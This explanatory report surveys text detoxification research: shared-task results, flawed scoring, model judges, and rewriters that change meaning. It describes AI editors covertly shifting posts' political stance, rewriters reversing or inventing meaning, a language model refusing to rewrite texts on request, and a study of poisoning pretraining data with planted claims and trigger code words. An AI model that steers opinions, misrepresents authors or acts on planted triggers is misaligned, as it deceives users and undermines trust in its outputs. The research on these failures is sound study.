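The 2024 competition covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Each language had 600 test sentences, mostly 5 to 20 words long. The teams received 400 training pairs per language before the final round, and they also had thousands of older pairs for English and Russian. A person had managed to rewrite every test sentence, so the results don't cover texts that have no neutral version.

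The organisers added four simple baselines for comparison. One copied the input, one deleted words on a list, and one translated the sentence into English, rewrote it and translated it back. For the fourth, they trained mT5, a multilingual model, on the pairs.

According to PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, the competition's page, human judgement is still the best basis for a final decision, so paid raters determined the official ranking by judging 100 sentences per language. A rewrite scored 1 for non-toxicity if they found it less toxic than the original, 0.5 if they found the two equally toxic, and 0 if they found it more toxic. It scored 1 for meaning if it meant the same as the original and 0 if it didn't, and 1 for fluency if it was at least as fluent. The organisers then multiplied the three scores as before. Under these rules an unchanged copy would score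 about 0.5, so a human score of 0.56 is only slightly better than leaving the text unchanged.

| Entry | Automatic, all languages | Human, all languages | Automatic, Chinese | Human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.201 | 0.925 |
| SmurfCat | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.178 | 0.598 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.147 | 0.534 |
| Cake | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.086 | 0.838 |
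| mT5 baseline | 0.315 | 0.541 | 0.096 | 0.435 |
| Deletion baseline | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.175 | 0.426 |
| Translation baseline | 0.205 | 0.411 | 0.027 | 0.344 |

SmurfCat, a team that trained a multilingual model on pairs of toxic and neutral texts, led the automatic ranking. Human raters preferred SomethingAwful, which prompted a version of Meta's Llama 3 that no longer refused to rewrite toxic text. Averaged over all languages, though, the same five entries led both rankings among those that people rated.

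Within single languages, the automatic and human scores no longer agree. In Chinese, the team Cake got half the automatic score of plain deletion but almost twice its human score. The human references got their lowest automatic scores in Chinese and Hindi (0.201 and 0.298), where they also got their highest human scores (0.925 and 0.965). A reference matches itself perfectly in ChrF, so the low automatic scores presumably come from the classifier or the similarity measure.

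In human ratings, the best rewriters of 2024 came close to people. The top entry scored above the references in English, Spanish, German, Arabic and Russian, while the references scored higher in Chinese, Hindi, Ukrainian and Amharic. The English lead, 0.907 to 0.885, could easily be chance, given only 100 sentences and so many entries to choose from, but the German lead, 0.889 to 0.715, is too large to be chance. No entry did well in every language. Cake had the best English and Chinese rewrites but scored 0.340 in Hindi, less than it would have earned by leaving the text unchanged.

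### The 2025 competition

In 2025 the organisers added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), each with 600 test sentences but no training pairs. For Japanese, the annotator had to go through 3,488 candidates to get 600 rewrites, mostly because the others were toxic from beginning to end.

The organisers also changed the scores, so that all three now depend on the human reference. Dementieva and colleagues describe the new rules in their 2025 overview. An output gets 0 for non-toxicity if the classifier finds it more toxic than the source, and 1 if the classifier finds it less toxic than the reference. For fluency, a model called xCOMET replaces ChrF. Its developers built it to rate translations, and it takes in the source, the output and the reference together. Similarity is now a weighted sum, for which Dang and D'Elia give the weights:

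similarity = 0.4 · cos(source, output) + 0.6 · cos(output, reference)

This formula favours the references, because it compares each of them with itself. In English, the human rewrites averaged 0.928 for similarity and unchanged copies averaged 0.892. Both averages imply a cosine of 0.82 between a toxic sentence and its human rewrite, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.928 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.892. An equally good human rewrite in different words would lose part of the 0.6 that the reference gets automatically. The references also got full marks for non-toxicity. Some of the gap between programs and people in the 2025 results therefore comes from how the score is calculated.

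Unchanged copies of the toxic text also score higher under the new rules. The rule that gives 0 for non-toxicity doesn't apply to them, because a copy is exactly as toxic as its source, and English copies averaged 0.533. Over the nine older languages, copying scored 0.475, compared with 0.126 under the 2024 rules. Scores from the two years are therefore not comparable, and a 2025 score of 0.5 is close to the score for leaving the text unchanged.

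In the table, "with pairs" means the nine languages that had training pairs, and "without" means the six that had none. The last two columns come from a language model used in place of human raters.

| Entry | Automatic, with pairs | Automatic, without | Model judge, with pairs | Model judge, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| Dang and D'Elia | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
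| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.691 |
| ReText.Ai | 0.670 | 0.623 | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4 baseline | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.715 | 0.662 |
| Deletion baseline | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.558 | 0.525 |
| Translation baseline | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.458 | 0.254 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.429 |

Dang and D'Elia came first on the automatic score in both groups of languages. In the first group, they led MetaDetox by only 0.0002. They had used the joint score and the references to choose among three rewrites of each sentence, and that alone could explain so small a lead. When a model judged the rewrites, they came second among the teams in both groups.

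Most rewriters did worse in the languages without training pairs. The average score fell by 0.04 for Dang and D'Elia's rewriter and by 0.10 for mT0, a model trained on pairs in the nine older languages. The reference rewrites and unchanged copies of the toxic sentences scored about the same in both groups of languages, so the new test sets were probably not just harder to score well on. In the new languages, translating sentences into English and back scored lower than leaving them unchanged.

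But training pairs matter less than the averages suggest. Dang and D'Elia's system scored 0.802 in French and 0.784 in Italian with no training pairs in either language. In Amharic, with 400 pairs, it scored 0.446, slightly below the score for leaving the text unchanged. They read 150 outputs per language and found that about 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. In a statistical analysis of their results, a language's resource level accounted for two-thirds of the variation between languages. This is a rough estimate from only fifteen languages, but it suggests that a rewriter depends heavily on how well its underlying model has already learned the language. For Tatar, the best automatic score went to a team that combined mT0 with a list of replacement words.

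There are no 2026 results to compare with these. The website of TextDetox, the project behind the competitions, lists two, in 2024 and 2025. Research on the task has continued, including El Attar and colleagues' work on toxicity lexicons, but without a new common test. Language models have improved a great deal since the May 2025 entries, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do.

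### Do the scores agree with people?

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compares the automatic scores with the human ratings from 2024, which cover 16,600 pairs of originals and rewrites. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score puts the rewrites in the same order as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. ChrF, one of the three factors in the 2024 joint score, had a correlation close to zero with the fluency ratings in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian, so it hardly measured fluency in these languages.

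xCOMET did better, but not as well as the organisers had suggested. PAN's page for 2025 reports a "perfect correlation" between such translation metrics and human ratings of fluency. Protasov and colleagues found a moderate correlation in Amharic and Russian and a weak one in German and Hindi. Part of the difficulty may lie in the ratings themselves. In the portion that the organisers later used to train a judge, 11,295 of 12,279 rewrites had passed as fluent, which leaves a score few differences to detect.

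A more serious weakness is that similarity scores rise with shared wording as well as shared meaning. In the 2025 English results, deletion scored 0.882 for similarity, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrites more freely, scored 0.768. A model trained on people's answers about meaning reversed the order, scoring deletion at 0.768 and o3-mini at 0.995.

For the same reason, these scores can miss a reversed meaning, such as CondBERT's compliment, and adding a reference to the formula does little to help. For example, "Always unscrew a tap before you shut off the valve under the sink" has exactly the same words as the correct advice, but following it would flood the kitchen.

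Teams can also tune their systems to the score. The organisers published their 2024 classifier, and the team MarSanAI used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. SmurfCat had its model write several candidates and kept the one with the best scores for non-toxicity and similarity. Dementieva and colleagues warned that some teams might have overfitted, meaning that their systems had learned to score well without necessarily rewriting well. The human ratings show little sign of this for these two teams. Raters placed SmurfCat second and gave MarSanAI's English rewrites 0.889, about the same as the references.

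Focusing on toxicity can still make rewrites worse overall, as happened to Lai-Lopez and colleagues in 2025. They trained the organisers' mT0 baseline further and ran extra passes on rewrites that still looked toxic. In English, non-toxicity barely rose, from 0.920 to 0.922, while similarity fell from 0.872 to 0.820 and fluency from 0.893 to 0.859. Over the nine older languages, the joint score fell from 0.675 to 0.612. The results don't show whether the extra training or the extra passes caused the decline.

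The 2025 scores also have a practical drawback for chatbot developers. They depend partly on a human reference, which new messages and training pages don't have. Developers can therefore use only the classifier and the similarity to the original, which don't distinguish good plumbing advice from its reverse.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a rewrite by comparing it with the original, without a reference. For the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, asking them the same questions that human raters had answered in 2024. They wanted the judge to be strict about meaning. In one example from their prompt, the original calls a political party "a gang of idiots", the rewrite is "They just dont know their stuff", and the correct answer is that the two differ in meaning.

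The organisers also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the human ratings. In most languages, its ratings of toxicity and meaning matched people's better than those of the larger models, which hadn't been trained on the human ratings, so it became the official judge of both. None of the models could judge fluency: their correlation with human ratings stayed below 0.35, and those trained on the fluency ratings labelled everything fluent. The organisers therefore kept xCOMET for fluency.

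The judge scored 100 sentences per language, and its scores changed some conclusions. On the automatic score, the trained mT0 had beaten GPT-4 in the nine older languages, so Dementieva and colleagues concluded that prompting alone is not enough. mT0 also beat GPT-4 on the judge's average score, but not in English, where GPT-4 scored 0.858, the human references 0.846 and mT0 0.843. o3-mini tied for first place with 0.893, although it was given only a basic instruction. The automatic score may have underrated prompted models because it rewards similarity to the references, and mT0 was trained on pairs written under the same guidelines.

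In six languages the model judge scored at least one program above the human references, although in French by only 0.001. Such a lead is plausible for English, where human raters in 2024 also scored a few programs slightly above the references. It is much less convincing for Hebrew, where the judge gave the human rewrites only 0.58 for keeping the meaning, compared with 0.977 for deleting listed words. A second person had checked the Hebrew rewrites for meaning, whereas the judge's training ratings included neither Hebrew nor the other five new languages. The judge may have based its scores on how much of the wording had changed. No people rated the 2025 entries, so its ranking for the six new languages remains untested.

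### Repeating older results without Perspective API

In early December 2026, Perspective API is still running but will close in less than a month. According to its closing notice, Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February and won't help users move to another tool. Anyone who doesn't already have the quota to score a large collection of text can therefore no longer get it.

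From January, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new text. Researchers can still reanalyse the scores they have saved, and a public archive holds scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. But if an older study reports that a rewriter lowered the average Perspective score from 0.8 to 0.2, no one will be able to test a new rewriter in the same way. Another classifier would have learned from different examples, so its scores wouldn't be comparable. Researchers could compare the two rewriters fairly by scoring both sets of outputs with the same replacement classifier, but only if the older study published its outputs. Even while the service ran, researchers couldn't be sure of reproducing a score exactly, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, which could change the score for the same text.

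The shared tasks are less affected, since anyone can download their classifiers, word lists and scoring code. They depend on Perspective API only for part of their data. The French team used it to select Reddit sentences that scored at least 50 out of 100 for toxicity, and the Italian team used it to exclude tweets that were too mild or too severe. The finished test sets remain usable, but nobody will be able to add to them using the same selection rules.

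## Can a rewrite be both faithful and harmless?

The multilingual competitions tested rewriters only on sentences that a person had already managed to rewrite. Such a test leaves out many toxic texts because no neutral version of them means the same thing. A faithful rewrite keeps the original message, so it can remove only the harm that lies in the wording. If the message itself is harmful, even a better language model can't make the text harmless without changing what it says.

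The table applies this test to five invented remarks about plumbing.

| Kind of text | Original | Faithful rewrite | Is the rewrite harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | "This damn valve is stuck again." | "This valve is stuck again." | Yes |
| Insult with a complaint inside | "The idiot who fitted this tap left it leaking." | "Whoever fitted this tap left it leaking." | Yes |
| Threat | "Send that plumber again and I'll break his fingers." | "If that plumber returns, I will injure him." | No |
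| Hateful claim | "Plumbers from that country are all crooks." | "Plumbers from that country are all dishonest." | No |
| Quoted slur | "He called my sister a [slur] and the manager laughed." | "He used an ethnic slur against my sister and the manager laughed." | Yes, but so was the original |

The threat also contains information worth keeping. "Please don't send that plumber again" is harmless and preserves the customer's request, but a firm that saw only this version wouldn't know that its employee was in danger. The quoted slur may be rewritten unnecessarily, because a word list can flag the text even though the writer is reporting abuse. Replacing the slur with a description of it keeps most of the report, but changing the sentence to "He was rude to my sister" hides the racism.

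Whether a rewrite is faithful also depends on what it has to preserve. The loosest standard covers only the factual claim, such as that the tap leaks. A stricter one adds what the writer is doing, such as complaining or joking. If the rewrite must also preserve the writer's feelings, even removing "damn" from the remark about the valve makes it less faithful. The usual definition of style transfer treats tone as style, which a rewriter may change. By contrast, *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of the meaning.

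### Leaving out hate and personal attacks

Wang and colleagues built ToxiRewriteCN, a Chinese parallel corpus whose rewrites are civil but keep the original feeling. Their motivating example is a customer who complains rudely about a slow delivery. A word filter blocks the message, and an overly polite rewrite causes the service agent to misread it. They wanted a rewrite that removes the insults but still sounds dissatisfied.

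They avoided the dilemma by excluding texts whose message was itself harmful. Starting from existing Chinese collections, they removed everything labelled as hate speech or as an attack on a group. They used Alibaba's language model Qwen-Max to check that the remaining texts were toxic, then kept only mild cases, in which the toxicity came from strong feeling rather than hatred or a personal attack, leaving 5,132 candidates. Qwen-Max drafted a rewrite of each, and three native speakers reviewed the drafts.

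| Reviewers' decision | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the draft | 482 | 9% |
| Corrected the draft | 1,085 | 21% |
| Discarded the text as not toxic | 709 | 14% |
| Discarded the text as too toxic | 2,856 | 56% |

A final check removed 11 more, so the corpus has 1,556 entries. All the candidates had passed a filter for unsuitable texts, which included a manual check, yet the reviewers found more than half of them too toxic to rewrite. This suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which texts a rewriter can handle. A high score on ToxiRewriteCN therefore measures how well a model softens angry complaints, not how it would treat a hateful claim.

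Wang and colleagues argue that other corpora should be equally selective. They say the Chinese part of the multilingual corpus contains many sentences with hate speech or attacks on identity, which are unsuitable for rewriting and make the results misleading. The high human ratings of the Chinese reference rewrites in 2024 are some evidence against this.

### Rewriting everything and adding a warning

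*DetoxLLM* calls a text non-detoxifiable if nobody can detoxify it without altering its meaning. Its developers included such texts when training their rewriter, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The rewriter learned from pairs written by ChatGPT, including some in which the harmless version had a different meaning, so it learned to produce something harmless in every case. A second program compares the rewriter's output with the original and warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed. It is a BERT classifier trained on ChatGPT's judgements of which pairs had the same meaning.

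The developers tested the detector on human-written pairs from ParaDetox, which it should accept. They also ran their own rewriter on toxic sentences that ParaDetox's workers had found impossible to rewrite, and the detector should flag all the results. It was right 82.73% of the time, compared with 79.33% for the best existing paraphrase detector.

A detector with that accuracy would still raise many false alarms. Suppose a rewriter changes the meaning of 100 texts out of 1,000, and the detector is equally accurate on changed and unchanged texts. It would catch 83 of the 100 and wrongly flag 155 of the other 900, so about two warnings in three would be false. A person can check one warning in seconds, but a developer with a billion rewritten pages can't check every warning.

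Researchers disagree about how often DetoxLLM changes the meaning. Yu and colleagues write that it "retains little of the original meaning". On the ParaDetox test sentences, they measured an average similarity to the original of 59.15 out of 100 for DetoxLLM's rewrites, compared with 77.33 for the human rewrites. A classifier rated about 95% of each set as non-toxic. *DetoxLLM* reports almost the same similarity on this test, 59.49.

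However, similarity scores are higher when texts share wording, and the rewriter had not been trained on ParaDetox. The developers also asked people to grade outputs for 200 texts from their own collection. The raters gave 67.5% of the rewriter's outputs one of the top two grades, meaning that they were non-toxic and kept the meaning, compared with 40.63% for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. "Little" therefore seems too strong, although about a third of the rewriter's outputs missed the top two grades on texts similar to its training data.

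Some of the published examples seriously change the meaning of the original. The developers gave the rewriter 15 short texts with disguised swear words. One told someone to "keep crying me a river" and then insulted them. The rewriter turned this sarcastic dismissal into encouragement, "Please continue to express your emotions freely, my friend." Another text called someone an idiot for no longer believing in national sovereignty, but in the rewrite the speaker says that he himself no longer believes in it. A smaller model trained on the same pairs turned a vulgar complaint about a place into "This place is truly amazing". All three outputs are polite, and a toxicity classifier would probably not flag any word in them.

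### Hate speech rewritten by a language model

*LLM in the Loop* presents PARADEHATE, a corpus consisting entirely of the material that ToxiRewriteCN leaves out. Its developers collected 11,905 posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech in four existing datasets, and asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one in neutral words while preserving its "core meaning and intent". The model refused to rewrite 4,103. A second, more detailed prompt produced rewrites for 474 of these, which left 3,629 posts, or 30% of the total, without one.

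The same model was also supposed to check its rewrites for meaning and toxicity, and the developers planned to discard any that failed. But GPT-4o-mini declined to rewrite 3,629 of the 11,905 posts, which leaves 8,276, exactly the size of the finished corpus. If the published counts are right, the checks removed no rewrites. Either the model found a faithful and harmless version of every post it agreed to rewrite, or it approved nearly anything it had written. The second explanation is much more plausible, because at least some of those 8,276 posts must have made hateful claims, and a rewrite can't preserve a hateful claim and still be harmless.

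The developers had first tried the checks on ordinary toxic text. They compared the model's judgments about meaning with a simple rule that counted two sentences as equivalent if their similarity exceeded 0.70. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.55. They also trained one version of BART on the model's rewrites of the ParaDetox sentences and another on the human rewrites. The first version's outputs scored 0.70 for similarity to the originals and the second's scored 0.85, so training on machine-written pairs seems to make a rewriter stray further from the original text.

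In one example from the paper, "Don't you have a brain?" becomes "Could you please consider a different perspective?" The original is little more than an insult, so the rewrite is a charitable guess at what the writer might have wanted. That guess may be right for a rude remark in an argument, but if someone writes that a minority should be expelled, a charitable guess would misrepresent them.

The refusals also don't show which posts have no neutral version. The developers suggest that some of the refused texts are meaningless or too toxic to rewrite. But in Yu and colleagues' test, a model also refused many sentences that people had already rewritten.

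### Losing the anger and the sarcasm

Even when a text has a good neutral version, a language model may produce a blander one. Wang and colleagues had 17 models rewrite the texts in ToxiRewriteCN and trained a classifier to label each output toxic, neutral or polite. A "neutral" rewrite kept the original feeling without the abuse, while a "polite" one had become too courteous. The table gives results for five of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

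| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Too polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o1 rarely made texts too polite, but they left more than a third of them toxic. GPT-4o removed more of the toxicity but also some of the emotion. Part of this trade-off may come from the classifier, which could easily confuse anger with abuse. Llama 3 8B did badly on both measures, so a weak model can leave some texts toxic and make others too polite.

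Conversations were harder to detoxify than single sentences. In multi-turn dialogues, fewer than 56% of the rewrites by GPT-4o and Qwen-Max passed a toxicity classifier, compared with 88% and 84% across the whole corpus. An insult in a dialogue may depend on something said three turns earlier, so a rewriter that looks only at the current turn can miss it.

Wang and colleagues also showed annotators 100 pairs of rewrites, each with one neutral and one overly polite version, and asked which better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity. The annotators chose the neutral version 79 times. This confirms that politeness obscures intent, but it doesn't show which version readers would rather receive. A moderator who wants to calm an argument might well choose the polite one.

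### Shifts in opinion and style

Language models can also change which side a text is on. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to edit human-written texts on 13 contested topics. The models turned single-sentence arguments into social media posts, and they improved existing Twitter posts in response to prompts such as "Write a more polished version of the following post". For both tasks, the models had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

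For each topic, the researchers built a classifier that scores a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They measured the shift by subtracting the original's score from the edited version's. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the Twitter posts against atheism and in favour of every other topic. The other models mostly shifted them in the same directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models shifted texts towards, and the death penalty among those they shifted texts away from.

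The researchers excluded posts that changed sides from the main analysis because they assumed users would notice and reject them. They counted these posts separately. The table shows the share of Twitter posts that the classifier placed on the opposite side after editing.

| Change | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against feminism to in favour | 60.8% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
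| In favour of feminism to against | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| In favour of atheism to against | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| Against atheism to in favour | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Against Donald Trump to in favour | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| In favour of Donald Trump to against | 7.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is much newer than the other two models and changed far fewer posts. It still moved nearly one in five anti-feminist posts to the feminist side, but hardly any posts the other way.

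Some of these changes are probably classifier errors. On feminism, the classifier was right only 82% of the time, its worst result on the Twitter posts. Random errors would affect both sides, as the similar Trump figures for Gemma might reflect, so they can't explain the gap between 60.8% and 0.4%, but a systematic error might explain part of it. If the anti-feminist posts in the data were ruder on average, the classifier may have learned to treat rudeness as a sign of opposition. It would then score a cleaned-up post as more favourable even if the argument was the same. This problem would be worse when measuring how detoxification affects opinions, because detoxification is meant to remove rudeness.

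Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the bias the models introduced as editors partly matched the opinions they gave when asked for a statement on each topic, with a correlation of 0.41. But the models' statements about atheism were favourable, while their edits still tended to shift posts against it. Asking a model for its opinion therefore doesn't reliably show how it will edit.

A model's instructions can also bias its output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a test of the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok supplies context for users' posts. On abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a line telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A line in a detoxification prompt meant to discourage hostility could have similar side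 effects.

A small bias can add up when one model edits everybody's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a model of a social network. In its simplest form, the AI replaces an opinion x with mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position that it treats as neutral and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls towards that position. Each person then averages an original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of others, with weight 1 − λ. If everyone starts with the same opinion x₀, the group settles at the value x* that satisfies

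x* = λx₀ + (1 − λ)(mx* + (1 − m)ν)

With the invented values x₀ = 0.4, ν = 0.8, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, a single edit moves an opinion from 0.40 to 0.44. The group ends up at about 0.51, which is past the midpoint and nearly three times as far from 0.40 as the single edit moves it. This result is calculated, not observed in real people, and it depends on everyone reading edited posts and giving them a lot of weight.

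Rewriting changes a text's style even when it preserves the content. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Most were stories, local news and research abstracts, which they used to track writing before and after ChatGPT appeared. They also had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite earlier texts written by people, using prompts such as a request to rephrase the text. The rewrites stayed very close to the originals in meaning, with 87% of the similarity scores above 0.95. But the texts became more alike, with the variance in their writing complexity falling by 21–50%. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, though the variance rose in at least one combination of model and prompt.

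The rewrites also made it harder to infer traits of the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess these traits and compared their F₁ scores on the original and rewritten texts. The F₁ score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the right cases with fewer false alarms. For age group, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 of random guessing. For political affiliation, it fell from 0.664 to 0.591, compared with 0.490 for random guessing. When the classifiers were wrong about the rewritten texts, they more often mistook the writers for older people, men and Democrats.

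Developers who rewrite toxic forum posts to keep a group's writing in a training corpus might therefore preserve the content but lose much of the group's way of writing. Sourati and colleagues did not test dialect, but individual rewrites show how regional or informal phrasing can disappear. In one example from *DetoxLLM*, the writer says they wouldn't spend "dollar one" in a racist place. The rewriter changed "dollar one" to "a single penny" and "racist" to "discriminatory", although neither was an insult.

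Neither the opinion study nor the style study tested detoxification specifically. Their prompts asked for better or clearer writing, few of the texts needed detoxifying, and Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded cases in which a model refused to edit offensive content. Detoxification might cause larger shifts, because it calls for a bigger change in tone, or smaller ones, particularly if the rewriter was trained on ParaDetox's lightly edited pairs. Finding out would require running the same measurements on a detoxification system.

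### Hostility in polite words

A rewrite can also fail in the other direction, by keeping a harmful message in words that a classifier no longer flags. The tests of PARADEHATE provide indirect evidence of how often classifiers miss such messages. As a baseline for real rewriters, the developers scored the hate posts unchanged, and the classifier rated 31% of them non-toxic. When they deleted only the words on a list of toxic terms, the share rose to 65%, although the shortened posts still scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals.

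Some of the 31% may not have been hateful, since annotators make mistakes. But those mistakes can't explain the rise to 65% after deletion. Removing the slur from "Throw the [slur] out of the country" leaves a sentence whose meaning is still clear from the rest of the post. A rewriter that removed only slurs could therefore score well on both toxicity and similarity without making the message any less hostile. If its developers also used the classifier as a reward in training, they would be teaching it to remove slurs and leave the hostility in place.

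DetoxLLM tested its rewriters on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech that is often implicit. It reports that two classifiers rated the rewrites less toxic than those of the ParaDetox model, and that the meaning stayed close to the original. A rewrite of a mildly worded hateful claim can hardly be both less toxic and faithful, because there is no rude wording to remove. The paper's measure of meaning, BERTScore, may be too generous. In the main test, the chat version of Llama 2 often answered with an apology and a refusal, yet its outputs still averaged a BERTScore of 84 out of 100, only four points below those of the finished rewriter.

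### Planted claims

False or manipulative claims don't have to be rude. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how someone could influence a language model by posting comments on other people's websites, where companies collecting training data would pick them up. It estimates that such comments could reach about 0.13% of the pages in a web corpus even after the usual filters, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one recent corpus.

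Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to improve the prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this rephrasing. They inserted several kinds of planted text into pages that had passed all the filters, split the pages into passages of at most 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each passage in high-quality English like Wikipedia's.

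| Planted text | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one brand or product is better than a rival | 300 | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer to a dangerous request | 300 | 70.0% |
| A code word meant to trigger that behaviour later | 300 | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a code word | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |

The paraphraser removed nearly everything that looked artificial and kept about two-thirds of the material written in ordinary sentences. That is what a faithful paraphraser should do, since it can't detect that a comment praising Boeing over Airbus is part of a campaign. Detoxifying wouldn't call for removing the comment either, because nothing in it is rude. If told to detoxify the harmful answers, however, the model might soften them or refuse. Graf and colleagues didn't give such an instruction, so their test measures how well harmful content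 survives rewriting in general.

Rewriting may even help propagandists. A partisan remark that looks like one stranger's opinion in a comment section looks like a fact when it is rewritten in encyclopedic prose. A polite version of a hateful claim could also be more persuasive than the original because it lacks the slurs that would make readers wary of the writer.

The model also dropped a third of the planted brand claims, which is a concern because nobody had asked it to remove them and it had no reason to treat them differently from ordinary statements. It may drop a similar share of honest remarks in the same comment sections, including good advice about valves.

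### Sorting, showing the changes and discarding

One response is to sort texts before rewriting them. Useful points surrounded by profanity and insults would go to the rewriter, reports of abuse would stay unchanged, and threats and hateful claims would be handled differently, such as with the counter-speech that Edman and colleagues propose for severe hate. This would prevent the worst changes of meaning. But a toxicity score can't guide the sorting, because it doesn't show whether the harm lies in the wording or in the message. Even careful selection can fail, as the many late discards from ToxiRewriteCN suggest. Current models would probably sort better than Qwen-Max did, though no one has published a test of this on the same texts.

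Another response is to show people what the rewriter changed. Besides its warning, DetoxLLM gives the user a short explanation of why the text was toxic. Two annotators judged 100 of these explanations and gave 86% the top grade for relevance and 70% the top grade for being convincing. This seems a good solution when someone is about to publish their own post, because they know what the text was supposed to mean and can reject a bad rewrite.

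Asking authors to check the rewrite works less well for subtle changes. An author would presumably notice if a rewrite made an anti-feminist post support feminism, but might accept a slightly milder, better-written version. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who wrote with an AI's help shifted their expressed opinions without realising it. For training data, there is usually no author to ask, so developers would have to rely on automatic detectors and spot checks.

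When a toxic text has no neutral content to preserve, the honest option is to discard it. Any harmless "rewrite" of a purely hateful post is a new statement that its author never made, and one rewriter of training data has reversed the meaning of such posts. In a conversation, this misrepresents the speaker. In a training corpus, it adds invented opinions that look as if people had written them. Developers can discard a hateful passage and still keep the page around it. For example, they can remove an answer that is nothing but abuse from a plumbing forum and keep the rest of the thread.

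## What is lost when toxic documents are filtered out of training data?

The usual filters drop the whole document that contains a hateful passage, though a developer could remove only the passage and keep the rest. How much useful text filtering removes depends on how the filter picks documents and on what else they contain.

### Addresses, word lists and scores

The filters that need the least computation check only a page's web address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the UT1 blocklist, a widely used source of addresses that schools use to control pupils' internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, including some social networks where users may post adult material. An address filter doesn't examine the text, so it discards every harmless post on a listed site and misses insults on, for example, a plumbing forum that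 isn't listed.

Other filters search the text for listed words. The list used for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, was meant to keep crude words out of a search engine's suggested completions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). It contains slurs but also the word "sex", and a single match was enough to exclude a document. According to Arnett and colleagues, the compilers of the ROOTS corpus dropped a text only if it had a high ratio of words typical of pornographic spam. Neither rule takes context into account. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all of them about female dogs or other animals.

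The third method is to score each document with a toxicity classifier and drop those above a threshold. Perspective API scores text from 0 to 1, and its documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). A lower threshold removes more of the toxic documents but also more of the harmless ones. Classifiers can take context into account, but they also respond to irrelevant cues. Arnett and colleagues tried one on old texts, and it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

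All three methods score each document as a whole, partly because web corpora store each page as one document. A single score doesn't show which sentence caused it, and checking every sentence of a huge corpus takes more work. Cutting out sentences also damages the remaining text, for example by leaving a forum reply without the question it answers.

### Why a good classifier can discard mostly harmless text

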